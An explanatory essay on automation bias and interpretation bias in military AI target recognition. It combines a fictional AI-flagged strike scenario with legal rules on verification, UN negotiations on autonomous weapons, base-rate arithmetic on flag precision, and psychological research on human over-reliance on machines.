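# Automation Bias and Interpretation Bias in Military Target Recognition

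## From an AI flag to a decision to strike

Military target recognition is the work of finding the people, vehicles and buildings that an armed force may attack, and of telling them apart from those it may not. Intelligence staff long did this by hand, from photographs, intercepted messages and informants. Some armed forces now leave part of the sorting to artificial intelligence. A classifier, meaning an algorithm that assigns a label or a score to each case, goes through the data and marks certain people or objects as possible targets. Each such mark is a flag. The classifier usually forms part of a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends or ranks options while a human keeps the decision. Most military systems of this kind are still in research and development, though some are now in the field, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026),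 in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Armed forces that use these systems generally require a person to approve or reject a flag before anyone acts on it. This review is meant to catch the software's mistakes, and how well it does so depends on how the reviewer interprets the flag. Reviewers may trust a flag too much, misunderstand what it means, or reject it when it is correct. The stakes are highest when the flag marks a person as a member of an armed group, because an error can kill a civilian and membership is very hard to check.

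### One man's flag

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows one such flag from beginning to end. The story is fictional and simplified, but Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, says advanced militaries already use the technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

Two neighbouring countries are at war, and one country's army is watching a town across the border from which the other country has launched attacks. The army's software scans satellite images for unusual changes and has flagged twelve sites in the past month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army puts a geofence around the building, a virtual boundary that logs the SIM card of every phone crossing it, and records dozens of visits a day. So far, nobody in the army has seen a person there.

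Then one SIM card enters the area and an alert reaches the analyst on shift. The phone sends a text message, which the software intercepts and translates. The translation contains the words "launching soon", and those words set off an emergency protocol. The analyst can see the original message but does not know the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. From telecoms registration records, the system matches the card to a 30-year-old man called Christo. (Registration shows who signed up for a SIM card. Someone else may be carrying the phone.)

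The army also runs a classifier over data it collects on all the town's residents: call records, social media connections, posts on open platforms such as Telegram, and footage from facial recognition cameras. The classifier scores each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. Christo scores seven, and the system labels everyone at seven or above a member. People choose this threshold, and lowering it to six would label more residents as members without any change in their behavior. The label also doesn't show whether someone scored seven or ten.

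Because the threat counts as imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review the supporting evidence and confirm or reject the rating. The file contains four social media posts, two of which the software has classified as endorsing the enemy's actions. About 20% of Christo's Instagram followers and 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the enemy army. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and hacked street cameras have recorded him near one of its main bases three times. The posts, calls and sightings alone make thirteen items, which leaves under fourteen seconds for each. The analyst skips the rest of the file and confirms the rating. None of the evidence shows Christo fighting, and a soldier's brother who lived near the base might well leave the same traces. Airwars invented the three-minute limit, so it is not evidence of how long real analysts take.

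The unit's command receives an intelligence report that the system generated from the confirmed rating. A commander who reads only that report is told that a named man is an active member of the enemy army, and would have to ask about the untranslated message, the choice of threshold and the unread part of the file. In the story, command signs off quickly and sends a surveillance drone. The drone's software picks out a truck, then two more, and four people loading what it labels large boxes or crates. It classifies the four as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected to the recent attacks and recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

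In many armed forces the file would also pass a legal adviser. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, requires its parties to make such advisers available to commanders. The adviser asks whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (the proportionality test). Both answers depend on labels that someone else has already applied. Juliette François-Blouin of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy writes in a post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that if a system has wrongly classed a group of civilians near a target as combatants, the proportionality assessment starts from the assumption that no civilians are there. If the file on Christo counts the four loaders as fighters, the expected civilian deaths come to zero, and the strike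 passes the test even if the loaders are civilians.

The commander then decides whether to strike. A force's own rules commonly require positive identification, a set standard of certainty that the target is what the force believes it to be. The crew that carries out the strike sees coordinates and video of trucks and men. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, often from overhead images again. They can see that the trucks burned and that people died, but not whether Christo belonged to the enemy army or was even among the dead. They can therefore miss a wrong flag at this last check and record the strike as a success.

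### What a camera shows

The software does two different jobs, one of which is image recognition. The drone's software draws a box around part of the video image and adds a label such as "truck" or "rifle". It typically uses a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from many labelled pictures. These programs make mistakes, especially in unfamiliar settings, but the picture remains visible, so an analyst who doubts that the object is a rifle can look again or call a colleague over.

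The other job, inferring membership, starts from records of who called whom, where a phone has been, and who follows whom online. Airwars describes programs built on decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and on random forests, which combine the results of many such trees. Such a program learns from the records of people the army has already listed as members. For Christo, it can compute only how closely his records resemble theirs. A score of seven isn't based on an image that an analyst could check, so verifying it would take a new investigation into why he made the calls and what took him past the base.

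A person belongs to an armed group through things like taking orders and having a role in it, and uniforms exist partly to make that membership visible. According to the Lieber Institute post, training a system to recognise uniforms or insignia does not help with non-state armed groups, or with civilians who join in the fighting, because these people often wear neither. Developers then have to model what a typical fighter looks like, using criteria such as age, gender and race. François-Blouin's example is the category "military-age men", which some defence and intelligence agencies have used in connection with drone strikes. Most fighters are men, but in a town where most of the men are civilians, the category is a poor guide to who is a fighter. Correctly recognising a rifle doesn't settle whether the person carrying it is a fighter either, since guards, police and farmers carry rifles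 too.

Military equipment is an easier case. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which concerns autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes tanks, missiles, military radars and warships as military objectives "by nature". It says a weapon aimed at them is much less likely to hit something civilian than one aimed at objects that are military only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example of such an object is a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to carrying passengers. This is a reason to be cautious about applying findings on aircraft or tanks to people. The trucks at the community centre are like the bus, because the software can correctly identify them as trucks without anyone knowing what is in the crates.

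In Christo's case, the two kinds of output end up in the same file. The score concerns one man's records, and the drone's labels concern four figures, three trucks and some boxes. The analyst added the claim that these men are moving weapons for an attack, which appears in neither output. Among real systems, press and research accounts associate Israel's Lavender mainly with scoring people and the US Project Maven with recognising objects in images.

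### Over-trust, misreading and rejection

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms of it. In a commission error, the user follows the machine's wrong advice, for instance by approving a flag on a civilian. In an omission error, the user misses something, such as a family walking into a building, because the machine did not point it out. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues note that people do this even when they have evidence that the algorithm would do better than the alternatives.

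Interpretation bias is a different error, in which a user takes an output to mean something other than what the algorithm computed. François-Blouin gives the example of an application that flags people who show signs of belonging to an armed group. The operator should check each person's status but instead reads the flag as a finding that the person is a member.

Suppose three analysts, Ana, Ben and Carla, each receive Christo's file. The score measures only how closely his records resemble those of known members, and all six of his calls went to his brother, a conscript. Ana shows automation bias. She knows what the score measures and that it can be wrong, but she approves the flag without opening the call log because the software has a good record. Ben shows interpretation bias. He reads the whole log carefully, but he believes a seven means the army has already established membership,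 so he uses the log to check that the phone is Christo's and then approves the flag. Carla shows algorithm aversion in a different version of the case, where Christo does belong to the enemy army and his messages include orders to a unit. She rejects the flag because she was embarrassed last week when the software flagged a schoolteacher, although it has been right more often than she has over the past year.

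Ana and Ben make the same decision and would look the same in a log of approvals, but they need different help. Ana needs a reason to open the file. More time or a warning about over-trusting machines would do little for Ben, because he opened the file and worked diligently on the wrong question.

The aim of review is calibrated reliance, which means following the machine's advice as far as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. To do this, a reviewer has to know what the classifier computed and look for evidence from other sources. If doubt remains, the reviewer should reject the flag or send it back for more work. François-Blouin cautions that requiring humans to check the output can introduce new biases.

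### The duty to verify

The oldest relevant rules do not mention machines. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are not civilians. Article 50 adds that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Together, these rules put the burden on the attacker, so nobody has to prove that Christo is harmless. But the treaty does not specify how much doubt is enough to protect him, and a score of seven out of ten appears to leave some. States commonly take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a real emergency can shorten the checking.

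The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol. The ICRC holds that the duty to verify also binds them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states. François-Blouin argues that the duty to take precautions begins well before a system flags a target. Commanders deciding whether to deploy a system should consider its confidence levels, the context in which it will run and the risk of automation bias among its users.

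### Newer policies on human judgment

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 policy as an example of national rules on human oversight. The directive does not define which levels are appropriate. It also concerns weapon systems. Software that scores phone records and passes the result to an analyst does not fire a weapon, so the directive is hard to apply to much of what happened to Christo before the strike.

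The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. It is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it as of October 2024, and Kahn and colleagues still gave that figure in May 2026. One clause asks states to train the people who "use or approve the use" of these systems to understand the systems' capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training would help Ben as well as Ana, at least if it covered what a score means. The clause does not mention the opposite risk of rejecting good advice.

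The most recent negotiated text comes from a United Nations group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft in 2024, which the group revised repeatedly. "Context-appropriate human control and judgment" was one of the two themes that drew the most attention in 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. By December of that year, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for such judgment and control, for training, and for measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but did not specify which measures would be enough.

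The group finished its work in the week of 31 August 2026. The United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows delegates still disagreeing about the paragraphs on bias. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is not an official record. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", arguing that precautions in attack are a duty. On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft with a change that bears directly on interpretation bias. The December text had asked states to ensure that a system's capabilities and limitations "are understood". According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording asked only that it be possible. This is a real concession, because a state could meet the new requirement even if an operator misunderstood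 the system, as Ben misunderstood a score that he could have understood.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus the next day. It keeps the requirement of human control and judgment but drops language on ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It is less clear whether the automation bias clause survived. Armenia had welcomed the safeguards on bias in the draft of 3 September. The following week, the chair presented the adopted text at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* and mentioned a broad range of risk mitigation measures, but did not name automation bias. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

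Like the US directive, the UN text would not cover much of Christo's case. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, but in the story people intervene at several points. The ICRC objected in August that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

States also disagree about what they have accepted. Türkiye said for the record on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that the specific forms and methods of human control were up to states. The review conference in November extended the talks by two years to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without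 committing to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

A rule can thus require a human decision without defining an adequate one. In the story, an analyst read part of a file and confirmed a rating, and a commander signed off. An army could present both acts as human judgment. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that oversight already satisfies the requirement of a human in the loop only nominally, because automation bias, incentives and the opacity of the systems undermine it. The duty to do everything feasible comes closest to a usable test because it concerns what the reviewer did, not just whether there was one. For Christo's analyst, the result depends on why there were only three minutes. If an attack really was about to begin, that may have been all the time available, but if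 the deadline came from a mistranslated text message, the army had time to wait for its translator.

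## What a classification means and how it is misread

More time would have helped Christo's analyst only if the analyst knew what a score of seven measured. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), the philosophers David Danks and Alex John London trace algorithmic bias to five sources, one of which is a user who misunderstands the output. They use "bias" neutrally, to mean any deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, legal or moral, and an algorithm can meet one while departing from another. Calling an algorithm biased without naming the standard therefore conveys very little.

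### Five sources of bias

Training data are the most familiar source of bias. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh streets would learn local driving habits, which is harmless there but a fault in a car meant for the whole United States. Focus bias comes from the information an algorithm uses or ignores. Using people's religion might help a classifier predict membership of an armed group slightly better but break a legal rule, so complying with the rule by ignoring religion would reduce accuracy.

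Processing bias arises inside the algorithm, often because developers put it there on purpose. Danks and London give the example of an autonomous weapon with an added module that stops it from firing at apparent combatants near a UNESCO-protected site. The module is meant to make the weapon depart from its own targeting calculation. Transfer context bias arises when someone uses an algorithm outside the setting its developers intended, for example by driving the American car in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left.

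Interpretation bias, the remaining source, is a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user needs. It can occur even when the training data are sound and the system is used where its developers intended. Danks and London give the example of a monitoring system that selects which people to watch most closely. One of its algorithms gives each person a "surveillance value". That number could measure how uncertain the system is about the person's identity, how likely the person is to be doing something worth watching now, or how closely the person resembles the bad actors in a large historical database.

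The right response to a high value depends on what the value measures. If it measures uncertainty about identity, someone should find out who the person is. If it measures present activity, someone should watch now, because the value may be out of date tomorrow. If it measures resemblance, someone has to check whether the resemblance has an innocent explanation. In this example, another piece of software uses the value, so it can be misread before any human sees the result.

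*Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) primer to which Danks contributed, makes the example more specific. One algorithm estimates the uncertainty about an individual's identity, and the monitoring system treats that estimate as the probability that the individual is a terrorist. Suppose six relatives share a phone, so the algorithm can't determine who is carrying it and returns an uncertainty of 0.9. The monitoring system would then treat whoever picks up the phone as 90% likely to be a terrorist. It would give a well-known commander whose identity nobody doubts a probability close to zero, even though the algorithm estimated the uncertainty correctly in both cases.

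### The algorithm's bias or the user's error

UNIDIR suggests that "user failure" is perhaps a more accurate description of misreadings like this. In its example, a commander has an autonomous weapon that fires on any ship crossing a certain boundary, but wrongly believes that it sorts ships into adversary and friendly. The weapon fires on friendly ships that cross the boundary and ignores hostile ones that stay just outside. The commander thinks the weapon is biased, although it has classified every ship correctly as inside or outside the boundary.

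Danks and London think "user error" is often too simple an explanation for a misread output. Developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every context, so users may have no documented meaning to check.

Both descriptions can be right, depending on what the developer supplied. If the training course, the manual and the screen all explain that a score of seven measures resemblance, a reviewer who takes it as proof of membership has made a mistake. If the screen shows the word "member" above a resemblance score, most careful reviewers would make the same mistake, and correcting them one at a time would leave the misleading label in place. UNIDIR also spreads responsibility more widely than its phrase "user failure" suggests. An agency that buys a system can require the developers to provide precise information about the training data and the intended uses.

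UNIDIR's best-documented case is civilian. Some courts and parole boards use algorithms to assess whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend. Users took the scores as the likelihood of another crime, but the algorithms predicted the likelihood of another arrest. The two differ wherever police watch some groups more closely than others. Users often knew something about local arrest practices and could have allowed for them, but they didn't use that knowledge because they misunderstood the output.

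An army's classifier learns who is a member of an armed group from the army's own records, which may be wrong. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) points out that developers often treat such records as "ground truth" when they are an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want to predict. Past decisions also determine which outcomes are known. Just as a university has no grades for applicants it turned down, an army knows little about residents it never investigated.

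Other accounts of bias in military AI use different categories. Bode and Bhila, writing on an ICRC blog in 2024, distinguish preexisting bias, which comes from society, technical bias, which comes from design, and emergent bias, which arises in use. Blanchard and Bruun (2024) use a similar three-part scheme in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*. Both accounts identify automation bias as a problem of use, but neither treats misreading as a separate category, so a policy based on them could address over-trust but overlook misunderstanding.

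The definition of bias can have the same effect. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) uses the word only for a system's unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people. That definition would not cover a reviewer's misreading of everybody's score in the same way, even if many civilians died as a result.

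### From a score to a belief

One way to misread Christo's file is to take similarity for probability. A man's call records may closely resemble those of known soldiers because he is a soldier, or because he is a barber, a medic or a taxi driver who works near their base. The probability that someone with a given score is a member depends on how many members and how many other people get that score. If investigators checked 200 residents who scored seven and found 30 members, a resident with that score would have a 15% chance of being a member. Without such a check, nobody knows the probability. SIPRI describes the outputs of these systems as statistical correlations and says they cannot replace the human, context-dependent judgment that the law requires.

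A rank is even less informative about certainty. If software lists a town's residents in order of resemblance to known fighters, someone will come first even in a town with no fighters. A score from 1 to 10 can also be a ranking, even if it doesn't look like one. Suppose a ten means only that a resident is in the top tenth of the town. If 2% of residents are fighters, then at most one in five people with a ten can be a fighter, even if the software has given every fighter a ten. A reviewer who reads a ten as near-certainty would be wrong about at least four in five of them.

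People also treat a label as a fact when it depends on a threshold the army chose. If the army sets the threshold at seven, anyone who scores seven or more appears as a "member" on the screen and in later reports. Headquarters staff who count these labels may believe they have measured the enemy's strength in the town, although a lower threshold would have given a higher count. A person whose score is near the threshold may also cross it for no meaningful reason. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a report for the ICRC, Holland Michel explains that machine learning systems may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs, and that it may be unclear why. Two men with nearly identical records could then score six and seven, and only the second would be labelled a "member".

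The wording of a classification probably matters. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that how a system presents its recommendations can predispose people to take them for granted, even when humans make the whole decision. Displaying "resembles known members, score 7" instead of "member" at least leaves open whether the person is a member.

"Unknown" means that a system has not identified something, but people can misread it as "enemy". Some identification systems for vehicles and aircraft recognise a signal from friendly forces and label anything that doesn't return it "unknown". That can include an enemy vehicle, an ambulance, a farmer's truck or a friendly vehicle with a broken transmitter. Laboratory experiments have tested how people respond to this label. Misreading an unknown person as an enemy also reverses the legal rule that someone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. UNIDIR's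 monitoring system makes the same mistake when it treats uncertainty about a person's identity as grounds for suspicion.

### Association, membership and lawful attack

Going from "associated with a group" to "may lawfully be attacked" requires a legal judgment, which a classifier cannot make. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) gives the ICRC's reading of the law. The ICRC adopted the guidance after five meetings of legal experts, but it is not binding, and the experts did not agree on all of it.

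Christo's case is relatively simple because his supposed army belongs to a state. National law generally defines who belongs to regular armed forces, and their members are not civilians, whatever job they do. If Christo is a serving soldier, the other side may generally attack him unless he is a medic or chaplain, is wounded, or has surrendered. If he left the army last year and returned to civilian life, he is a civilian again, although his old contacts may keep his score high.

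Non-state armed groups rarely enrol people formally. People may be affiliated with such a group by choice, through forced recruitment, or through clan or family. Affiliation alone does not remove a person's protection from attack. Melzer rejects "abstract affiliation" and family ties as tests of membership because these tests invite mistakes and abuse. This is a problem for a classifier that uses calls and social media connections, because much of what it measures is affiliation.

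In Melzer's account, a person is a member of such a group only if they have a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. This includes planning and commanding attacks as well as carrying them out. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight continuously can qualify even before a first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists do not qualify unless they also take a direct part in the fighting, and neither do people who only buy, smuggle or maintain weapons outside specific military operations. They remain civilians even if they do a great deal for the group, though the state can prosecute them.

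A civilian can still lose protection for a time through direct participation in hostilities. Melzer sets three conditions, all of which a specific act must meet:

- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The harm must result directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
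- The purpose of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

The loss of protection lasts as long as the act, including preparation for it and travel to and from it. A member with a continuous combat function loses protection for as long as they keep that function.

Suppose four people in a town that an armed group controls all call one another, so a classifier might give them the same score. Dina commands a squad, and her sister Gita phones her daily. Emil runs the group's radio station. Farid, a shopkeeper, joined one mortar attack on Tuesday night and went home. Under the ICRC's reading, only Dina may be attacked on Wednesday morning. Farid could have been attacked on Tuesday night, but a score built from months of phone records cannot show whether he is taking part in hostilities at a particular moment. If he kept joining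 attacks, his conduct might eventually show a continuous combat function.

*Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the test the United States uses, which is set out in the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual. The Manual accepts formal evidence of membership, such as a rank or an identity document, and also behavior, such as following the group's directions or travelling along particular clandestine routes. Critics worry that this test could expose people to attack when they have only weak links to a group's military operations. The test is also closer to what software can measure, since phone locations can reveal a person's route, but cigarette smugglers may use the same route.

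A label such as "member" depends on a definition that someone chose before training began. An analyst whose army follows the ICRC's definition of membership could receive a flag from a program trained on a much broader one, and the analyst could not tell this from the label alone.

### How many flags are correct

Even when everyone agrees on what a member is, a reviewer needs to know how often the flags are right. This depends on the classifier and on the base rate, the share of the population who are members. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 2%, or 20,000, are members. A classifier that finds 90% of the members flags 18,000 people correctly and misses 2,000. If it also flags 1% of the 980,000 non-members, it adds 9,800 false flags. Of the 27,800 people flagged, 18,000 are members, so the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 65%.

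An error rate of 1% among non-members has thus produced a list on which 35% of the people are not members, because the territory has 49 non-members for every member. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of non-members, it produces 98,000 false flags. The list grows to 116,000 people, and only about 16% of them are members.

In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of members whom the classifier finds, and f the share of non-members whom it wrongly flags, then:

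precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds that a randomly chosen adult is a member are 1 to 49. The better classifier flags 90% of members and 1% of non-members, so a flag from it multiplies the odds by 90, giving 90 to 49. The worse classifier is only nine times as likely to flag a member as a non-member, so a flag from it raises the odds to 9 to 49.

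The table compares the two classifiers with a rule that flags nobody.

| Method | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision | All adults sorted correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finds 90% of members, wrongly flags 1% of others | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% | 98.8% |
| Finds 90% of members, wrongly flags 10% of others | 18,000 | 98,000 | 16% | 90% |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | none to measure | 98% |

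The rule that flags nobody is "98% accurate" because 98% of the adults are not members. It finds no members, yet by this measure it beats the second classifier and comes within a percentage point of the first.

The phrase "90% accurate" can therefore mislead, because it can mean that the classifier finds 90% of members, that it sorts 90% of all adults correctly, or that 90% of the people it flags are members. The second classifier in the table is 90% accurate in the first two senses, but its precision, the third sense, is 16%. A reviewer deciding about a flagged person needs to know the precision. To reach 90% precision in this territory while finding 18,000 members, a classifier could wrongly flag only 2,000 non-members, or about one in 490. The figure of about 90% that press accounts give for Israel's Lavender can't be interpreted without knowing which of these measures it describes.

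Precision can also change from place to place. Suppose the army takes the better classifier to a second territory, where only 0.2% of adults are members. Even if it still finds 90% of members and wrongly flags 1% of others, its precision falls from 65% to about 15%. Reviewers who learned to trust the flags in the first territory would see no warning of this on their screens. UNIDIR notes that an algorithm with too few training examples may have to rely on an assumed base rate, and a wrong assumption can produce serious errors even if developers do everything else correctly.

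The legal definition reduces the share of correct flags further. Suppose the classifier learned from a list that included financiers, propagandists and other supporters, and only half of the 20,000 "members" have a continuous combat function. If it flags that half at the same rate as the other members, 9,000 (32%) of the 27,800 flagged people have such a function. Under the ICRC's reading, the other 18,800 are civilians, and a reviewer who believed that a flag identified a lawful target would be wrong about all of them except any who were taking part in an attack at the time.

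### Skewed records behind a neutral label

The calculation treats false flags as evenly spread across the population, but skewed training data can concentrate them on particular groups. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a system whose developers assumed that prepaid phone cards indicate an enemy. If migrant workers also rely on prepaid cards, the system may mark them as threats. It may also mistake armed men on a hunt or at a festival for fighters. Bruun and Bo consider the danger greatest when the enemy wears no uniform.

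A reviewer cannot see the assumption about phone cards in the score the system produces. The reviewer sees a seven and cannot tell from it that the man would have scored five with a monthly phone contract. A reviewer who knew this could ask whether the man was a migrant worker.

Age, sex and dress can affect a classification in the same way. François-Blouin, in the Lieber Institute post, cites research finding that US forces had a lower threshold for killing men than women in drone attacks under Presidents Bush and Obama. A system trained on records of those attacks could learn that difference. She also describes a 2009 study in which American cadets responded faster and more accurately to pictures of guns after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. She expects something similar from software if most of the armed people in its training photographs are Middle Eastern men. The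 software might rely on ethnicity or sex instead of the weapon and still display the label "armed".

Disability can affect a label too. SIPRI warns that a system with little data on people with psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairments might classify shouting or a failure to respond as hostile. A deaf man who keeps walking after a warning could then appear to the reviewer as a threat.

Regional bias can arise from correct records. Blanchard and Bruun explain that an armed force will have found more targets in the places it has watched more, and its data will reflect this. Suppose two villages each have 10,000 residents, 200 of whom belong to an armed group. The army has watched the northern village closely and identified 100 members there, but only 10 in the southern village. Everyone on its list is a member, but a program that learns from the list will still treat living in the north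 as a sign of membership, because northern residents appear on it ten times as often. Deleting addresses may not help if phone masts or dialects also reveal where people live.

Reviewers can then make the problem worse by approving the flags. If the army adds approved flags to its list and retrains the program on that list, the north will look more dangerous each time. Bode and Bhila describe this kind of loop affecting people of a particular sex and appearance from one neighbourhood. They add that targeting systems may start with a modest number of suspects and connect more and more people to them.

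Data can also leave people out. In an example from SIPRI, a system that uses phone activity to estimate whether civilians are present could miss people with limited phone or internet access. Another system might fail to detect people in wheelchairs because its training images contained none. A commander who reads "no civilians detected" as "no civilians present" would then underestimate the harm an attack may cause.

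SIPRI based its report on a literature review, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. Its examples show how errors could plausibly arise in military systems, but not how often they do. The case of the algorithms that predicted arrests is firmer evidence that users can miss a skew in the data when they misunderstand the output.

A reviewer who knows about a skew can correct for it. Danks and London suggest that users who cannot remove a bias from an algorithm may compensate for it, for instance by refusing to act on the output alone. In the northern village, the reviewer could treat the score as a reason to investigate but disregard it when deciding whether the person is a member. To do this, the reviewer would need to know how the army had compiled its list.

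### Misreading with and without over-trust

UNIDIR's ship commander shows how interpretation bias can occur without automation bias. The commander could distrust the weapon's sensors, check every ship's position by radar before allowing the weapon to fire, and still sink a friendly vessel. The radar checks would confirm that the ship had crossed the boundary, which the weapon had already reported correctly.

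The reverse can happen with a drone's image label. Suppose the software labels a shovel "rifle". The analyst knows that the label is an estimate based on shape and that the software sometimes confuses tools with weapons, but approves the label without looking closely at the picture on the screen because the last fifty were right. This is automation bias without interpretation bias, since the analyst understood what the label meant but relied on it too much.

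In practice, interpretation bias often causes automation bias. A reviewer who hears that the better classifier in the table is "98.8% accurate" may assume that 98.8% of its flags are right and approve almost all of them. Only 65% are right, so this is over-reliance by definition, but the reviewer may be relying on the machine exactly as much as the misunderstood number seems to justify.

Misreading can also lead to algorithm aversion. A person flagged by the second classifier is nearly eight times as likely to be a member as an adult picked at random, but a reviewer who learns that only 16% of its flags are correct might dismiss them all as worthless. A flag may be a good reason to investigate someone, though it is nowhere near enough to justify attacking them. An experiment that records only how often people agree with a machine cannot separate these causes. The experimenters would also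 have to ask participants what they thought the output meant.

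## Why people over-rely on machines, and how over-reliance is measured

Ana approved Christo's flag without opening the call log because the software had a good record. Psychologists and engineers explain such behavior in several ways, and their explanations differ on what would have made her open the log. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits, hospitals and online experiments, so it applies only indirectly to analysts who review flags on people.

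### Shortcuts and divided attention

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied automated cockpits in the 1990s, described the machine's advice as a mental shortcut. People try to save effort when they make decisions, and accepting an answer takes less effort than finding and checking information. In one of Mosier's flight simulations, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

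If this explanation is right, people who over-rely should look at less evidence, and they should do better when they have a stronger reason to make the effort. An experiment with 120 medical students and simulated prescribing software supports the first prediction. Wrong advice led to many more errors than no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found support for the second prediction in a flight simulation. Participants made fewer omission and commission errors when told they would have to justify their strategies and results, as Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.

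*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) puts more weight on attention. Its review found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. They attend less to the task that a machine seems to be handling well. An analyst watching three video feeds while a classifier scores residents might therefore miss a wrong score that they would catch on a quiet shift. Removing two feeds would help this analyst, but not Ana if she saw no point in checking. Divided attention also can't be the whole explanation, because Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in a scan.

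### Trust, authority and responsibility

People may also rely too much on a machine because they overestimate how well it performs. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. A reviewer with too much trust in a machine can read the file carefully, see the contrary evidence, and still give the machine's score more weight.

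Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and use "weak" for cases where the person never looks at the contrary evidence. Their main example of the strong form is a study of 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in samples with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates with AI, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the software. Doing so improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's reliability warrants, even if users defer because they are unsure and the tool has served them well. But the experiment did not control for confidence, so it cannot show how many of the 38 harmful changes were unreasonable when the experts made them.

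People can also defer to a machine as an authority when it has no record of good performance. In a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants first judged whether another player would cooperate and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. If reviewers respond to flags this way, the words "AI assessment" on a screen could sway them before they know anything about the classifier.

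A reviewer may also follow a machine without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools for predicting reoffending. Many did not find the tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. An analyst who expects punishment for rejecting a correct flag, but not for approving a wrong one, has the same incentive, and better information about the classifier's error rate would not change it.

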